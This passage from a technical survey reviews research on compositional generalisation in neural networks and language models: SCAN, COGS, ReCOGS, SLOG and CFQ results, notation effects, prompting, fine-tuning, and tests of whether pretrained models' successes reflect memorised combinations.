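They checked this by cutting the connections that feed the decoder its own previous output. They also reversed the dataset, so that the network reads actions and writes a command, and called the result NACS. Writing a command requires memory, because a network that has begun one of several valid commands has to finish that one. Four left turns, for instance, could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". Any command that produces the right actions counts as correct. The table shows results for a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM,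 with attention.

| Test | Full network | Without previous outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 100% | 100% |
| NACS, random split | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| NACS, "turn left" | 55.9% | 16.9% |

The reduced network was much better than the full one at SCAN's "turn left" test but much worse at the same test in NACS, the reversed version of SCAN. On the "jump" test, the full network scored 12.5% in SCAN and 0% in NACS. Reduced networks were also slightly worse than full ones at translating between English and French, so SCAN can rank networks differently from a practical task.

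A good score on SCAN may show only that a network has learned which actions go with which phrase, although translating phrase by phrase is arguably a simple kind of composition, since it combines known parts in a regular way.

### Higher scores and scattered errors

Other types of network scored considerably higher. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, used a convolutional network, which processes several neighbouring words at once instead of one at a time. It averaged 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right".

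Dessì and Baroni found that the error rate was about the same for every word. If the network had learned most of the rules and missed a few, such as the rule for "thrice", its errors should have been concentrated in commands with those words. The outcome could also depend on the verb. The network carried out "jump left after walk" and "run around right" correctly, but it left out the jump in "jump left after run" and stopped too early in "walk around right". SCAN treats all four verbs identically, so a rule for verbs should not distinguish between them. Dessì and Baroni concluded that the network had generalised widely without anything like rule-based reasoning.

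The clustered errors on "turn left" and the scattered errors here both count against rules, because neither pattern matches the loss of a particular rule. The LSTM could use both "and" and "turn left" in other commands, and the convolutional network could use "after" with some verbs but not others.

Scattered errors could still come from a general procedure that works on imperfect inputs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the SCAN commands. To measure how much the representations of different words overlapped, they averaged the network's internal activity across the commands containing each word and measured the angles between these averages. The networks failed more often on commands whose words had overlapping representations. The researchers attribute this to interference between words, which makes each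 word harder for the network to recover. A network with a sound procedure for "after" could therefore fail with "run" but succeed with "walk".

This finding seems to conflict with that of Patel and colleagues, whose networks did better when "jump" was close to other verbs. But Patel and colleagues compared verbs that can replace each other, while Lu and colleagues compared words that occur in the same command. A verb may need to be similar enough to other verbs for the network to treat it like them, but different enough to be told apart from them in a command like "jump after run".

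Transformers perform differently again. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, found that a standard transformer did poorly on "jump" and very well on "around right". They then added a gate that scales the attention mechanism's output, and let the network learn how much weight to give words at each distance. The next table compares the results.

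| Network | "jump" | "around right" |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Standard transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| Transformer with both changes | 43.0% | 92.6% |

The two splits evidently measure different abilities, as Loula and colleagues had suspected, so a single figure for "compositional generalisation on SCAN" would hide the difference. The figures are also best cases, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the highest test scores.

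### Solutions built for SCAN

By 2021 several specialised methods could solve the "jump" and "around right" splits. They differ in how much of the generalising the network does itself.

One approach adds artificial examples to the training data. The program in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2019) takes a template from one training example and fills it with fragments from others. It has no access to the test commands, and many of its examples are irrelevant to them. But some use "jump" in new ways, such as "jump opposite left thrice after turn opposite right". Patel and colleagues object that a network trained on such examples is no longer solving the original problem, because the program has already inferred that "jump" can go where other verbs go.

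The network may generalise beyond the augmented examples it is trained on. In *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020), the augmentation program incorrectly produced JUMP JUMP JUMP WALK for "walk twice after jump twice", but the network trained on its examples gave the correct answer. The network also gave the correct answer for "run right after jump twice", a command the program had not generated. By then it had seen "jump" in many other combinations, so this resembles success on the random split more than success on the jump test. Augmentation does not always help with new combinations of modifiers. *TreeMix* (2022) generates all the combinations of "jump" with words like "left" and "around", but performs weakly on "around right".

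Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, replaced words with slots before training. Their program finds recurring templates, turns "look opposite left" into something like "W_1 opposite W_2", and puts the original words back after the network produces its output. When the template is right, the network gets the same input for "jump" as for any other verb. A standard transformer trained this way scored 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". Some templates were misleading. For example, "turn around right" and "walk around right" fit the same one, although "turn" adds no action of its own.

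Researchers have also changed the network's design. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) adds a component that translates single words directly, and most versions of the model reached 99% on "jump" in at least one run. The network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did well when "right" directly followed a verb, but failed with "opposite right" and "around right". Treating a new word as a verb and combining two modifiers seem to need separate solutions.

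*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a network that writes a grammar from examples. An ordinary program then applies the grammar, and one of these grammars solves SCAN. The rules can be read directly instead of inferred from the score or the errors. But the researchers designed the network to write rules, so its success does not show that an ordinary network would find them.

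Lake and Baroni warned in 2018 that special copying mechanisms might solve SCAN without helping elsewhere, and Csordás and colleagues report that SCAN-inspired methods brought limited gains on other datasets. Chaabouni and colleagues examined this with translation. Their changes to the transformer had no direct benefit when training data was plentiful, but improved a standard translation score by up to 13.1% for Nepali and Sinhala, where data was limited.

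They also built a version of the jump test from real English and French sentences. In training, "response" appeared only with "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test paired it with adjectives like "new", which come before the noun. The modified transformer did 14% better than the standard one at including both the right noun and the right adjective. The modification therefore helped beyond SCAN, though mainly where examples were scarce.

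### Step-by-step prompting

Large language models can attempt SCAN without being trained on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a version of GPT-3 on the length split. It scored 16.7% when the prompt contained 14 commands with their answers, and 16.2% when the prompt also explained the reasoning behind each answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

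Their new method, least-to-most prompting, has two stages. Eight further examples show the model how to break a command into parts, ordered from simple to complex. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes:

1. "look right"
2. "look around right"
3. "look around right thrice"
4. "walk twice"

The model then translates the parts one at a time, and each answer goes back into the prompt before the next question. This raised the score to 99.7%, and Zhou and colleagues found the same accuracy on the other splits.

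The score depends on a good deal of help. The 14 worked examples were meant to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, which is feasible because the grammar has only about 20 rules. The model also wrote its answers in a short notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded into full sequences, so it never had to write 48 actions in a row. The other two methods used the same notation, so the improvement came from the decomposition, which followed a procedure the researchers supplied.

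*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) counts this result among the evidence that compositional behaviour can emerge in a model trained to predict text. That fairly describes what the model did with the prompt, since it had to break up thousands of commands that were not among the examples. But as a test of whether a network discovers rules, it is very different from the original experiment, because Lake and Baroni's networks had to find the rules in thousands of commands, while the model was given them one by one in the prompt.

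The model still misapplied the rules on 13 of the 3,920 commands, in seven cases because it treated "after" as "and". In one of these seven, it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order. In another case, it correctly repeated an action four times for "around", then wrote 9 repetitions instead of 12 when it had to triple the result. Two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0% and 60.7% with the same method, so success still depended on how reliably the model could follow the rules in the prompt.

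## COGS and CFQ, where new words and new structures are tested apart

SCAN's "jump" split tests whether a network can use a new word in familiar phrases, and its "around right" split tests whether it can build an unfamiliar phrase from familiar words. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) tested both abilities in a fragment of English and called them lexical and structural generalisation. They chose each gap in the training data by hand. A few months earlier, a team at Google had built a larger dataset, CFQ, and used an algorithm to divide it so that the combinations in the training and test sets differed as much as possible.

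### From sentences to logical forms

In COGS, a model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. The logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" is:

∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The agent is the one who eats, and the theme is the thing eaten.

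"Hedgehog" occurs in just one training sentence, as the subject. The test contains sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The other training sentences show how objects work, so the model has everything it needs. This is one of 21 cases, which fall into five groups:

- Nine cases put a noun or verb in a new grammatical role. Some of these words, like "shark", occur in training only on their own.
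- Six put a verb in a new construction. For example, the model learns from "The book was squeezed" and must interpret "The girl squeezed the strawberry".
- Three pair a noun with a verb that gives it a new part in the event. The cobra appears in training only in "A cobra helped a dog", where it is the agent. In the test it freezes, which makes it the theme.
- One moves a longer phrase. Training includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but never a subject with such a modifier, as in "The cake on the table burned".
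- Two nest phrases more deeply, either clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that ...") or modifiers ("the ball in the bottle on the table ..."). Training goes to depth 2, and the test runs from 3 to 12.

The 18 cases in the first three groups test lexical generalisation. The other three, in the last two groups, test structural generalisation, because their sentence structures are new.

Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch on 24,155 examples and tested them on 21 cases, with 1,000 sentences for each. On new sentences of the same kind as the training examples, the networks scored 96–99%. Across the 21 cases, the Transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that read the sentence in both directions 16%. Accuracy varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The table shows some of the averages.

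| Case | Kind | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb to passive | lexical | 99% | 48% |
| Object to subject ("cockroach") | lexical | 87% | 51% |
| Subject to object ("hedgehog") | lexical | 31% | 18% |
| Isolated noun to object ("shark") | lexical | 6% | 1% |
| Modified object to modified subject | structural | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper clauses | structural | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper modifiers | structural | 0% | 2% |

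The lexical scores were low partly because the crucial words were rare. When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 examples of each word instead of one, the Transformer's overall score rose to 63% and the LSTM's to 54%. People need far fewer examples. In an experiment Kim and Linzen cite, children just under three used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it in eight active sentences.

Later models closed most of the lexical gap but not the structural one. The pretrained model T5 scored 97% on the lexical cases, 9% on deeper modifiers and 0% on the other two structural cases. Its overall score was still 83%, because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, and a model that got only those right would score 85.7%. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that lexical generalisation in COGS amounts to filling fixed templates. A network could fill them by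 applying a rule about nouns, or by treating "hedgehog" like the nouns it most resembles.

### How much depends on the notation

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) found in *ReCOGS* that scores on COGS depended heavily on the notation Kim and Linzen chose for writing meanings. COGS writes x₄ as three symbols: "x", an underscore and "4". Deleting the first two throughout the dataset changes no meanings, but it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that move from subject to object. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to predict an "x" after a comma. That pair occurs 44,846 times in the training data, while a comma followed by "Emma", the most common name, occurs 4,279 times. This may also explain why names were harder than common nouns in the original experiment, which had puzzled Kim and Linzen.

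The depth cases had a different problem. Deeper sentences are longer, so their logical forms contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the words. This added long outputs but no deeper nesting, and accuracy on the depth cases rose well above the best published results.

The numbering also affects modified subjects. In training, phrases like "on the table" always follow the verb, so they have fairly high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence ("The box in the tent Emma lent") and inserted "um" at random places. This raised the Transformer's score on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%, and the LSTM's from 0% to 8.7%. Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised the scores to 82.7% and 88.7%, provided that the logical form used the same label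 for both kinds of modifier.

Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier failure mostly to the numbering. But "a leaf painting the spaceship" is a modified subject, and the original training set has none, so the largest gains may come partly from a smaller structural gap between training and test sentences.

Wu and colleagues' revised dataset, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any answer that is correct apart from the choice of numbers. On modified subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both networks did better overall with the original numbering restored, so the old notation made some parts of the task easier and others harder.

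### Seventeen structural cases

Three cases are too few to support a general claim about structure. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) added 14 more, including relative clauses ("the cat that Emma found") and questions with "who" and "what". Its scoring ignores differences in numbering and in the order of the formula's parts. It also added standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, as a hint that such phrases need not be objects.

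None of the three Transformers tested scored above 40.6%, although two, T5 and LLaMA, were pretrained. The AM-Parser scored 70.8%. It first predicts a tree that shows how the parts of the meaning fit together, then builds the logical form from the tree.

SLOG separates the effects of depth and length by training models on depths up to 2 and on depth 4, then testing them on depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. The Transformer trained from scratch scored 0% on depth-3 sentences with clauses nested in the middle, like "the dress that the store that the woman that Mike knew liked sold", even though its training included deeper ones. On deeper modifiers, the three Transformers scored 29–46% when the output was no longer than the longest in training, and 0% when it was longer. Length therefore matters a great deal, as Wu and colleagues had found, but depth also makes the task harder.

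The results for modifiers show what kind of sentence causes trouble. In all four examples below, "on the mat" modifies a noun in a role that never had a modifier in training.

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100% |
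| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on the mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

The scores are lowest when "the mat" stands between the verb and a noun that belongs with it. The Transformers often interpreted "A cat on the mat froze" to mean that the mat froze. Li and colleagues also found errors that fit a rule such as "attach the modifier to the noun right after the verb", which is correct for every full sentence in training. A network that fails a structural test may therefore have learned a different rule from the one the experimenters intended.

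The AM-Parser had the opposite weakness. It handled every deeper sentence correctly but failed on every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because its trees cannot represent the crossing links that such questions need. Both results follow from what its designers built in. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, came close to the AM-Parser's score with a neural cellular automaton, in which a network repeatedly updates each cell using its neighbours. This system learns its rules from the data and scored 67.3%.

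### Is the structural test fair?

A learner that sees modifiers only in objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Wu and colleagues note that many languages treat subjects and objects differently in other respects. Children hear some evidence against this conclusion. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen counted 13 modified subjects and over 100 modified objects, along with many free-standing phrases like "a disk from a game".

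Geiger and colleagues (2019) define a test as fair only if training has shown how each operation applies to every form of input it will receive. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, observe that all three structural cases in COGS do not meet this definition. They consider it too strict, since it would rule out most of what structural generalisation means, and offer another explanation for the low scores.

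Their explanation is based on type diversity, the number of different ways a grammar builds a given kind of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" as a second. COGS has about 500 nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase. A network therefore has plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but almost none that different kinds of noun phrase are.

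Moisio and colleagues added adjectives, plurals and tenses to COGS and SLOG, and generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN. Models tended to generalise better when their training data had more type diversity, and this association was equally strong in lexical and structural tests. The result extends Patel and colleagues' finding that a network learns to use "jump" once its training includes enough other verbs. It also suggests that the gap between lexical and structural generalisation comes largely from the datasets rather than from the Transformer.

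### Measuring how new the combinations are

Every gap in COGS reflects a linguist's idea of what a learner should be able to do. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) used a calculation to choose the gaps instead. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who made them. The model translates each question into a query for the Freebase database. For "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, the query is "select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}".

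A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which ones it used. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules "atoms" and combinations of them "compounds". They wanted a split in which atoms are about equally common in training and test, while compounds are as different as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

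To compare the two sets, let p_k be the share of compound k in training and q_k its share in the test. The Chernoff coefficient measures how far the two distributions overlap:

C_α = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two divergences are:

atom divergence D_A = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated for atoms  
compound divergence D_C = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated for compounds

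Suppose that the four combinations in the example have these shares:

| Combination | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "who" + "direct" | 45% | 5% |
| "did" + "produce" | 45% | 5% |
| "who" + "produce" | 5% | 45% |
| "did" + "direct" | 5% | 45% |

Each verb and each question form occurs in half of the examples in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For the compounds:

C₀.₁ = 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) + 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) = 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.85  
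D_C = 1 − 0.85 = 0.15

If training had only the first two combinations and the test only the last two, every product would be 0 and the divergence would be 1. Including a few examples of the test combinations in training lowers the divergence from 1 to 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they cared more about whether a combination occurs in training at all than about how often. The full calculation also covers larger combinations, weighted to avoid counting the same material twice.

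An algorithm then assigned questions to training or test one at a time, maximising the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at about 0.02 or less. The three splits, called MCD1 to MCD3 (for maximum compound divergence), had compound divergences of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split by output length. The next table shows how three networks performed after training from scratch on about 96,000 questions.

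| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%. On MCD1, the most common error was leaving something out. For example, when a question was about someone who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best network's output omitted "executive produced".

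### A chosen gap and a measured one

When a network fails on "hedgehog" as an object, the experimenter knows exactly which generalisation it has failed to make, but cannot tell this from a score of 18% on an MCD split. Kim and Linzen object that these splits need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. At a compound divergence of 0.7, training and test also still share some combinations, whereas Kim and Linzen made sure that the combinations they tested never appeared in training.

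CFQ does more to keep the parts as familiar in the test as in training. "Hedgehog" occurs once in the COGS training set and in 1,000 test sentences, so a low score may reflect the word's rarity as much as the new combination, as the experiment with 100 examples showed. In CFQ, the individual rules are about as common in training as in the test. The measure is also graded, so researchers can compare splits of different datasets and draw a curve instead of reporting a single pass or fail. The curve slopes downward, as one would expect if the learner relies on similarity to its training examples rather than on rules.

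The curve does not show that divergence causes the errors. Moisio and colleagues found that more diverse training data helped the networks, which they note contradicts compound divergence as an explanation. A high-divergence split may be hard because its training set contains each structure in too few forms.

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method from artificial questions to existing datasets of real ones by defining atoms and compounds from the output alone. For example, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and longest(river) is a compound. This version requires only that each atom occur at least once in training.

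### Two fine-tuned models in 2026

In May 2026, Fu and Liu reported how two ways of training the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B affected their results on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the correct output one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, which they applied after a round of supervised training, the model writes eight complete answers to each question. The algorithm scores each answer against the average of the eight and makes the better ones more likely.

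Fu and Liu tried two rewards. The first was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The second gave partial credit for using the right primitives and for arranging primitives in the right pattern, even if they were the wrong ones. JUMP JUMP LTURN, for instance, has the pattern "first, first, second". The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, exact-match reward | Llama, partial credit | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, exact-match reward | Qwen, partial credit |
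|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, mean of MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

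Reinforcement learning helped on every test, though usually by only a few points. The CFQ scores are more than four times those of the 2019 networks, which had no pretraining. The COGS scores are less encouraging because all of them are below 85.7%, so either model could have reached its score without getting any structural case right.

The largest gain was on SCAN's length split, where Llama's exact-match accuracy rose from 11.9% to 23.4%. Even at 23.4%, its answers contained 98% of the required actions and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, so most of the answers marked wrong were partly correct.

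Fu and Liu split the models' incorrect answers for CFQ and GeoQuery into sequences of three tokens, left out those that also occur in the correct answer, and checked how common the rest were in the training data. The supervised models' errors contained more common sequences than the errors of the models trained by reinforcement, so the supervised models relied more on familiar fragments when they failed to build the right combination. Li and colleagues had seen the same tendency in the Transformers they tested on SLOG. One would expect this of a learner that draws on remembered examples, but the analysis covers only the wrong answers and does not show how the models produced the right ones.

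Fu and Liu then let the models try each question several times and counted a success if any answer was correct. On the length split, the supervised Llama rose from 11.0% with one attempt to 23.8% with ten, while the version trained with partial credit rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%. The supervised model could already produce nearly as many correct answers but was often more likely to give a wrong one. Reinforcement learning mostly made the correct answers more likely and added little to the range of combinations the model could handle.

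### Larger models

Both of these models date from 2024 and, with seven or eight billion weights, are small by current standards. A larger model had already done better in 2022, using a more elaborate form of the least-to-most prompting that solved SCAN. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, the model first analyses a sentence's grammar through a series of prompts. A program uses this analysis to pick training examples that cover the sentence's parts, and the model then translates a series of simpler sentences before the full one. The method scored 99.2% on COGS and 95% on CFQ's MCD splits, where it drew its examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions.

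The COGS result used a simplified notation without numbered variables, and Wu and colleagues showed that this notation loses part of the meaning. In it, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could refer to two different zebras. The high score therefore does not measure whether the model can keep track of who is who, one of the harder parts of the task. For the COGS result, the researchers also supplied the method for breaking up sentences, as they had for SCAN.

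The training data of the strongest models of 2026 is not public, so their scores on COGS or CFQ would be hard to interpret. For this reason, *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces a similar test with visual patterns, reports results for leading models only as a reference. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) still describes language models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, despite superhuman results on some tasks.

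In one set of experiments, they used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, such as finding passages in a long text, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model improved on the short versions but much less on the long ones. They also trained it inside a harness, a program that keeps the text outside the prompt and lets the model write code to search it or pass short pieces to fresh copies of itself. With the harness, its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones.

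The model had learned to write programs that work on inputs of any length. When code alone can solve a task, the network only has to write a program that contains the general rule explicitly. Other tasks require judgement about each piece of text, so the copies must also handle their pieces correctly. Each copy then works on a short input of a familiar kind, even though the whole task is new.

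## Whether a combination is new to a pretrained model

The pretrained model T5 got nearly all the lexical cases in COGS right, but it had an advantage over networks trained from scratch. The COGS training sentences never use "hedgehog" as an object, but T5 had already been trained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly includes sentences that do, such as "She fed the hedgehog". Its correct answers may therefore come from memory.

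### Replacing the withheld words

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Paul Smolensky examined this problem by replacing the 21 words whose use COGS restricts with items that T5 could not have encountered in pretraining. In one version, they used letter strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", and searched C4, the public web collection used to pretrain T5, to confirm that the strings were absent. In the other, they replaced each word with a new token that had its own embedding, so nothing from pretraining applied to it directly. They then trained T5 on COGS until it got every training sentence with a new word right.

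They also added a comparison that COGS lacks, in which the word appears in a new sentence but keeps its familiar role, as in "The bahufowu ate the donut".

| Form of the restricted words | All COGS test cases | Lexical cases only | New sentence, familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented letter strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random starting values | 32% | 37% | 79% |
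| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 6% | 7% | 38% |

The overall score fell by 14 to 19 percentage points with letter strings and by 51 points with the better kind of new token. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

The last two columns complicate that conclusion. With letter strings, T5 did at least as well on the lexical cases as when the word kept its familiar role. It evidently had trouble with strange words in any position, so most of the fall in accuracy need not come from losing memorised combinations. With randomly initialised tokens, accuracy was 79% in the familiar role and 37% in the lexical cases, so here the new use itself caused errors. The model could produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers in the lexical cases contained at least one.

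A system that operates on symbols should perform equally well whether a noun is "hedgehog", "bahufowu" or a new token, provided that it has learned the training sentences. T5's performance varied greatly between them. A smaller T5 scored 75% on new tokens with no pretraining and only 28% after full pretraining. The scores for intermediate amounts rose and fell (52% after 50 million tokens of text, 79% after 100 million), so accuracy did not decline steadily with more pretraining. One possible explanation is that a fully pretrained network depends on how the embeddings of real words are arranged, and a random embedding does not fit that arrangement. The artificial embeddings that worked in Kim and Lee's study of "a" and "an" resembled those of real words.

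*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends the replacement test and reports the same result, that pretrained models did much worse with unfamiliar words while models without pretraining did not. This is expected, because "hedgehog" is as arbitrary as "bahufowu" to a network that starts from random weights.

Some of the benefit of pretraining comes from something more general than exposure to the test words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, considerably improved generalisation on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse.

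### Word pairs that a search does not find

Researchers can also use real words and look for combinations missing from the training text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports such a search on text generated by GPT-2. In eight cases, the model added a prefix or ending to a stem that occurred in the preceding text but nowhere in its training data. For example, it formed "the Overloveds" from "Overloved", the name of a book series. The study counts these cases as composition rather than analogy, because a model is unlikely to have learned what a completely new stem resembles. However, GPT-2 processes words in pieces, and a piece such as "loved" would have appeared in its training data.

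Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked whether a thing described by an adjective and a noun still belongs to the noun's category. A yellow flower is a flower, and a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but most people say a fake watch is a watch. The answer depends on both words, so knowing how "fake" usually affects the answer is not enough.

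The dataset has 798 pairs, made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns, with human ratings from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these pairs, 180 never occur in C4, which Ross and colleagues used as a stand-in for the tested models' training text because the companies behind the models had not disclosed it. A pair that is absent from C4 may still occur in another collection, but it must be rare. The ratings had not been published when the models were trained.

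For 28 of the pairs, the researchers wrote two short contexts that led to different answers. For example, a fake crowd is still a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but not if it is made up of painted dummies. The best models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, did about as well as people. All models did as well on pairs missing from C4 as on common ones, except a version of Llama 2, which chose "unsure" more often for the missing pairs. However, only six of the 28 pairs were missing from C4, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

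The full set of 798 pairs had no contexts, and people often disagreed about them. Ross and colleagues first counted a model's rating as correct if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The best models were correct on up to 95% of the pairs, and again did well on those missing from C4. But a program that ignored the noun and gave one fixed rating for each of the two types of adjective did almost as well, and only the largest Llama 3 beat it. The program's ratings don't depend on whether a pair is new, so equal scores on common and missing pairs do not by themselves show that a model combined the two words.

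A second comparison program worked by analogy. To rate a pair, it averaged the human ratings of common pairs with similar adjectives and nouns. The larger models did better than this program, and Ross and colleagues inferred that the models were doing something more sophisticated than simple analogy. The result counts against this program, but the program used an older kind of word embedding to measure similarity, and a better measure could narrow the gap.

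Their strictest test compared the full distribution of human ratings with the probabilities a model gave the five answers. The largest Llama 3 came reasonably close for 75% of the pairs, and whether a pair was common or missing made no detectable difference. It had more trouble with unusual cases. People's ratings varied widely on whether a homemade cat is a cat, while the model put almost all its probability on its being one. When the researchers had it write short stories about each pair first, the stories included knitted and cardboard cats, and its answers for this pair moved closer to people's. Over the whole dataset, though, writing stories first lowered the share of close matches to 61%.

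### Removing a construction and training again

Searching someone else's training text can only show what a model has seen, but researchers who train their own models can control it. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They chose a rare English construction, "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained their models on the BabyLM collection of 100 million words, which is small enough to search and to use for many training runs. They found 2,448 examples of the construction, about 0.02% of the utterances, and removed them all.

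The test used 2,027 sentences with the construction that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each had four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase by

score = (1 / length) × log [ P_model(phrase, given the words before it) / P_words(phrase) ]

where P_words depends only on how common the individual words are. Dividing by it keeps a phrase from winning merely because its words are frequent. A model got an item right only if the correct phrase outscored all four faulty ones, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time.

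Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without any examples of the construction scored 47%. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored 0%. In another version of the text, the researchers replaced each example with an impossible word order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored 37% on the impossible order and about 43% on the real one, even though the real one never appeared in their training text.

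The search could have missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample it found 17 of 18, and the one it missed was probably a typing error. To be safe, Misra and Mahowald assumed they had missed 300. They replaced 300 of the real examples with examples in an impossible order and checked whether so few were enough to teach the models that order. The results barely changed, so a few hundred missed examples of the real order probably do not explain the 47%.

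They then looked for the source of the 47% by also removing related constructions from the training text. Phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural quantity as a single unit. Models trained without them gave the unseen construction a considerably lower probability. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which most resemble the target, made almost no difference, which counts against the view that the models simply swapped "a" for "the" in a similar phrase. Part of their success did come from a more superficial pattern, though. "A" is about 15 times as likely to precede an adjective as a number, and balancing the two frequencies also lowered the scores.

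The experiment guarantees novelty about as well as any test of ordinary English can. Although the construction was absent from training, the models still had plenty of related evidence, as any learner of English does. The method requires training from scratch for every question, which limits it to small models. Misra and Mahowald also tested only whether the models accept the construction, not whether they interpret it correctly.

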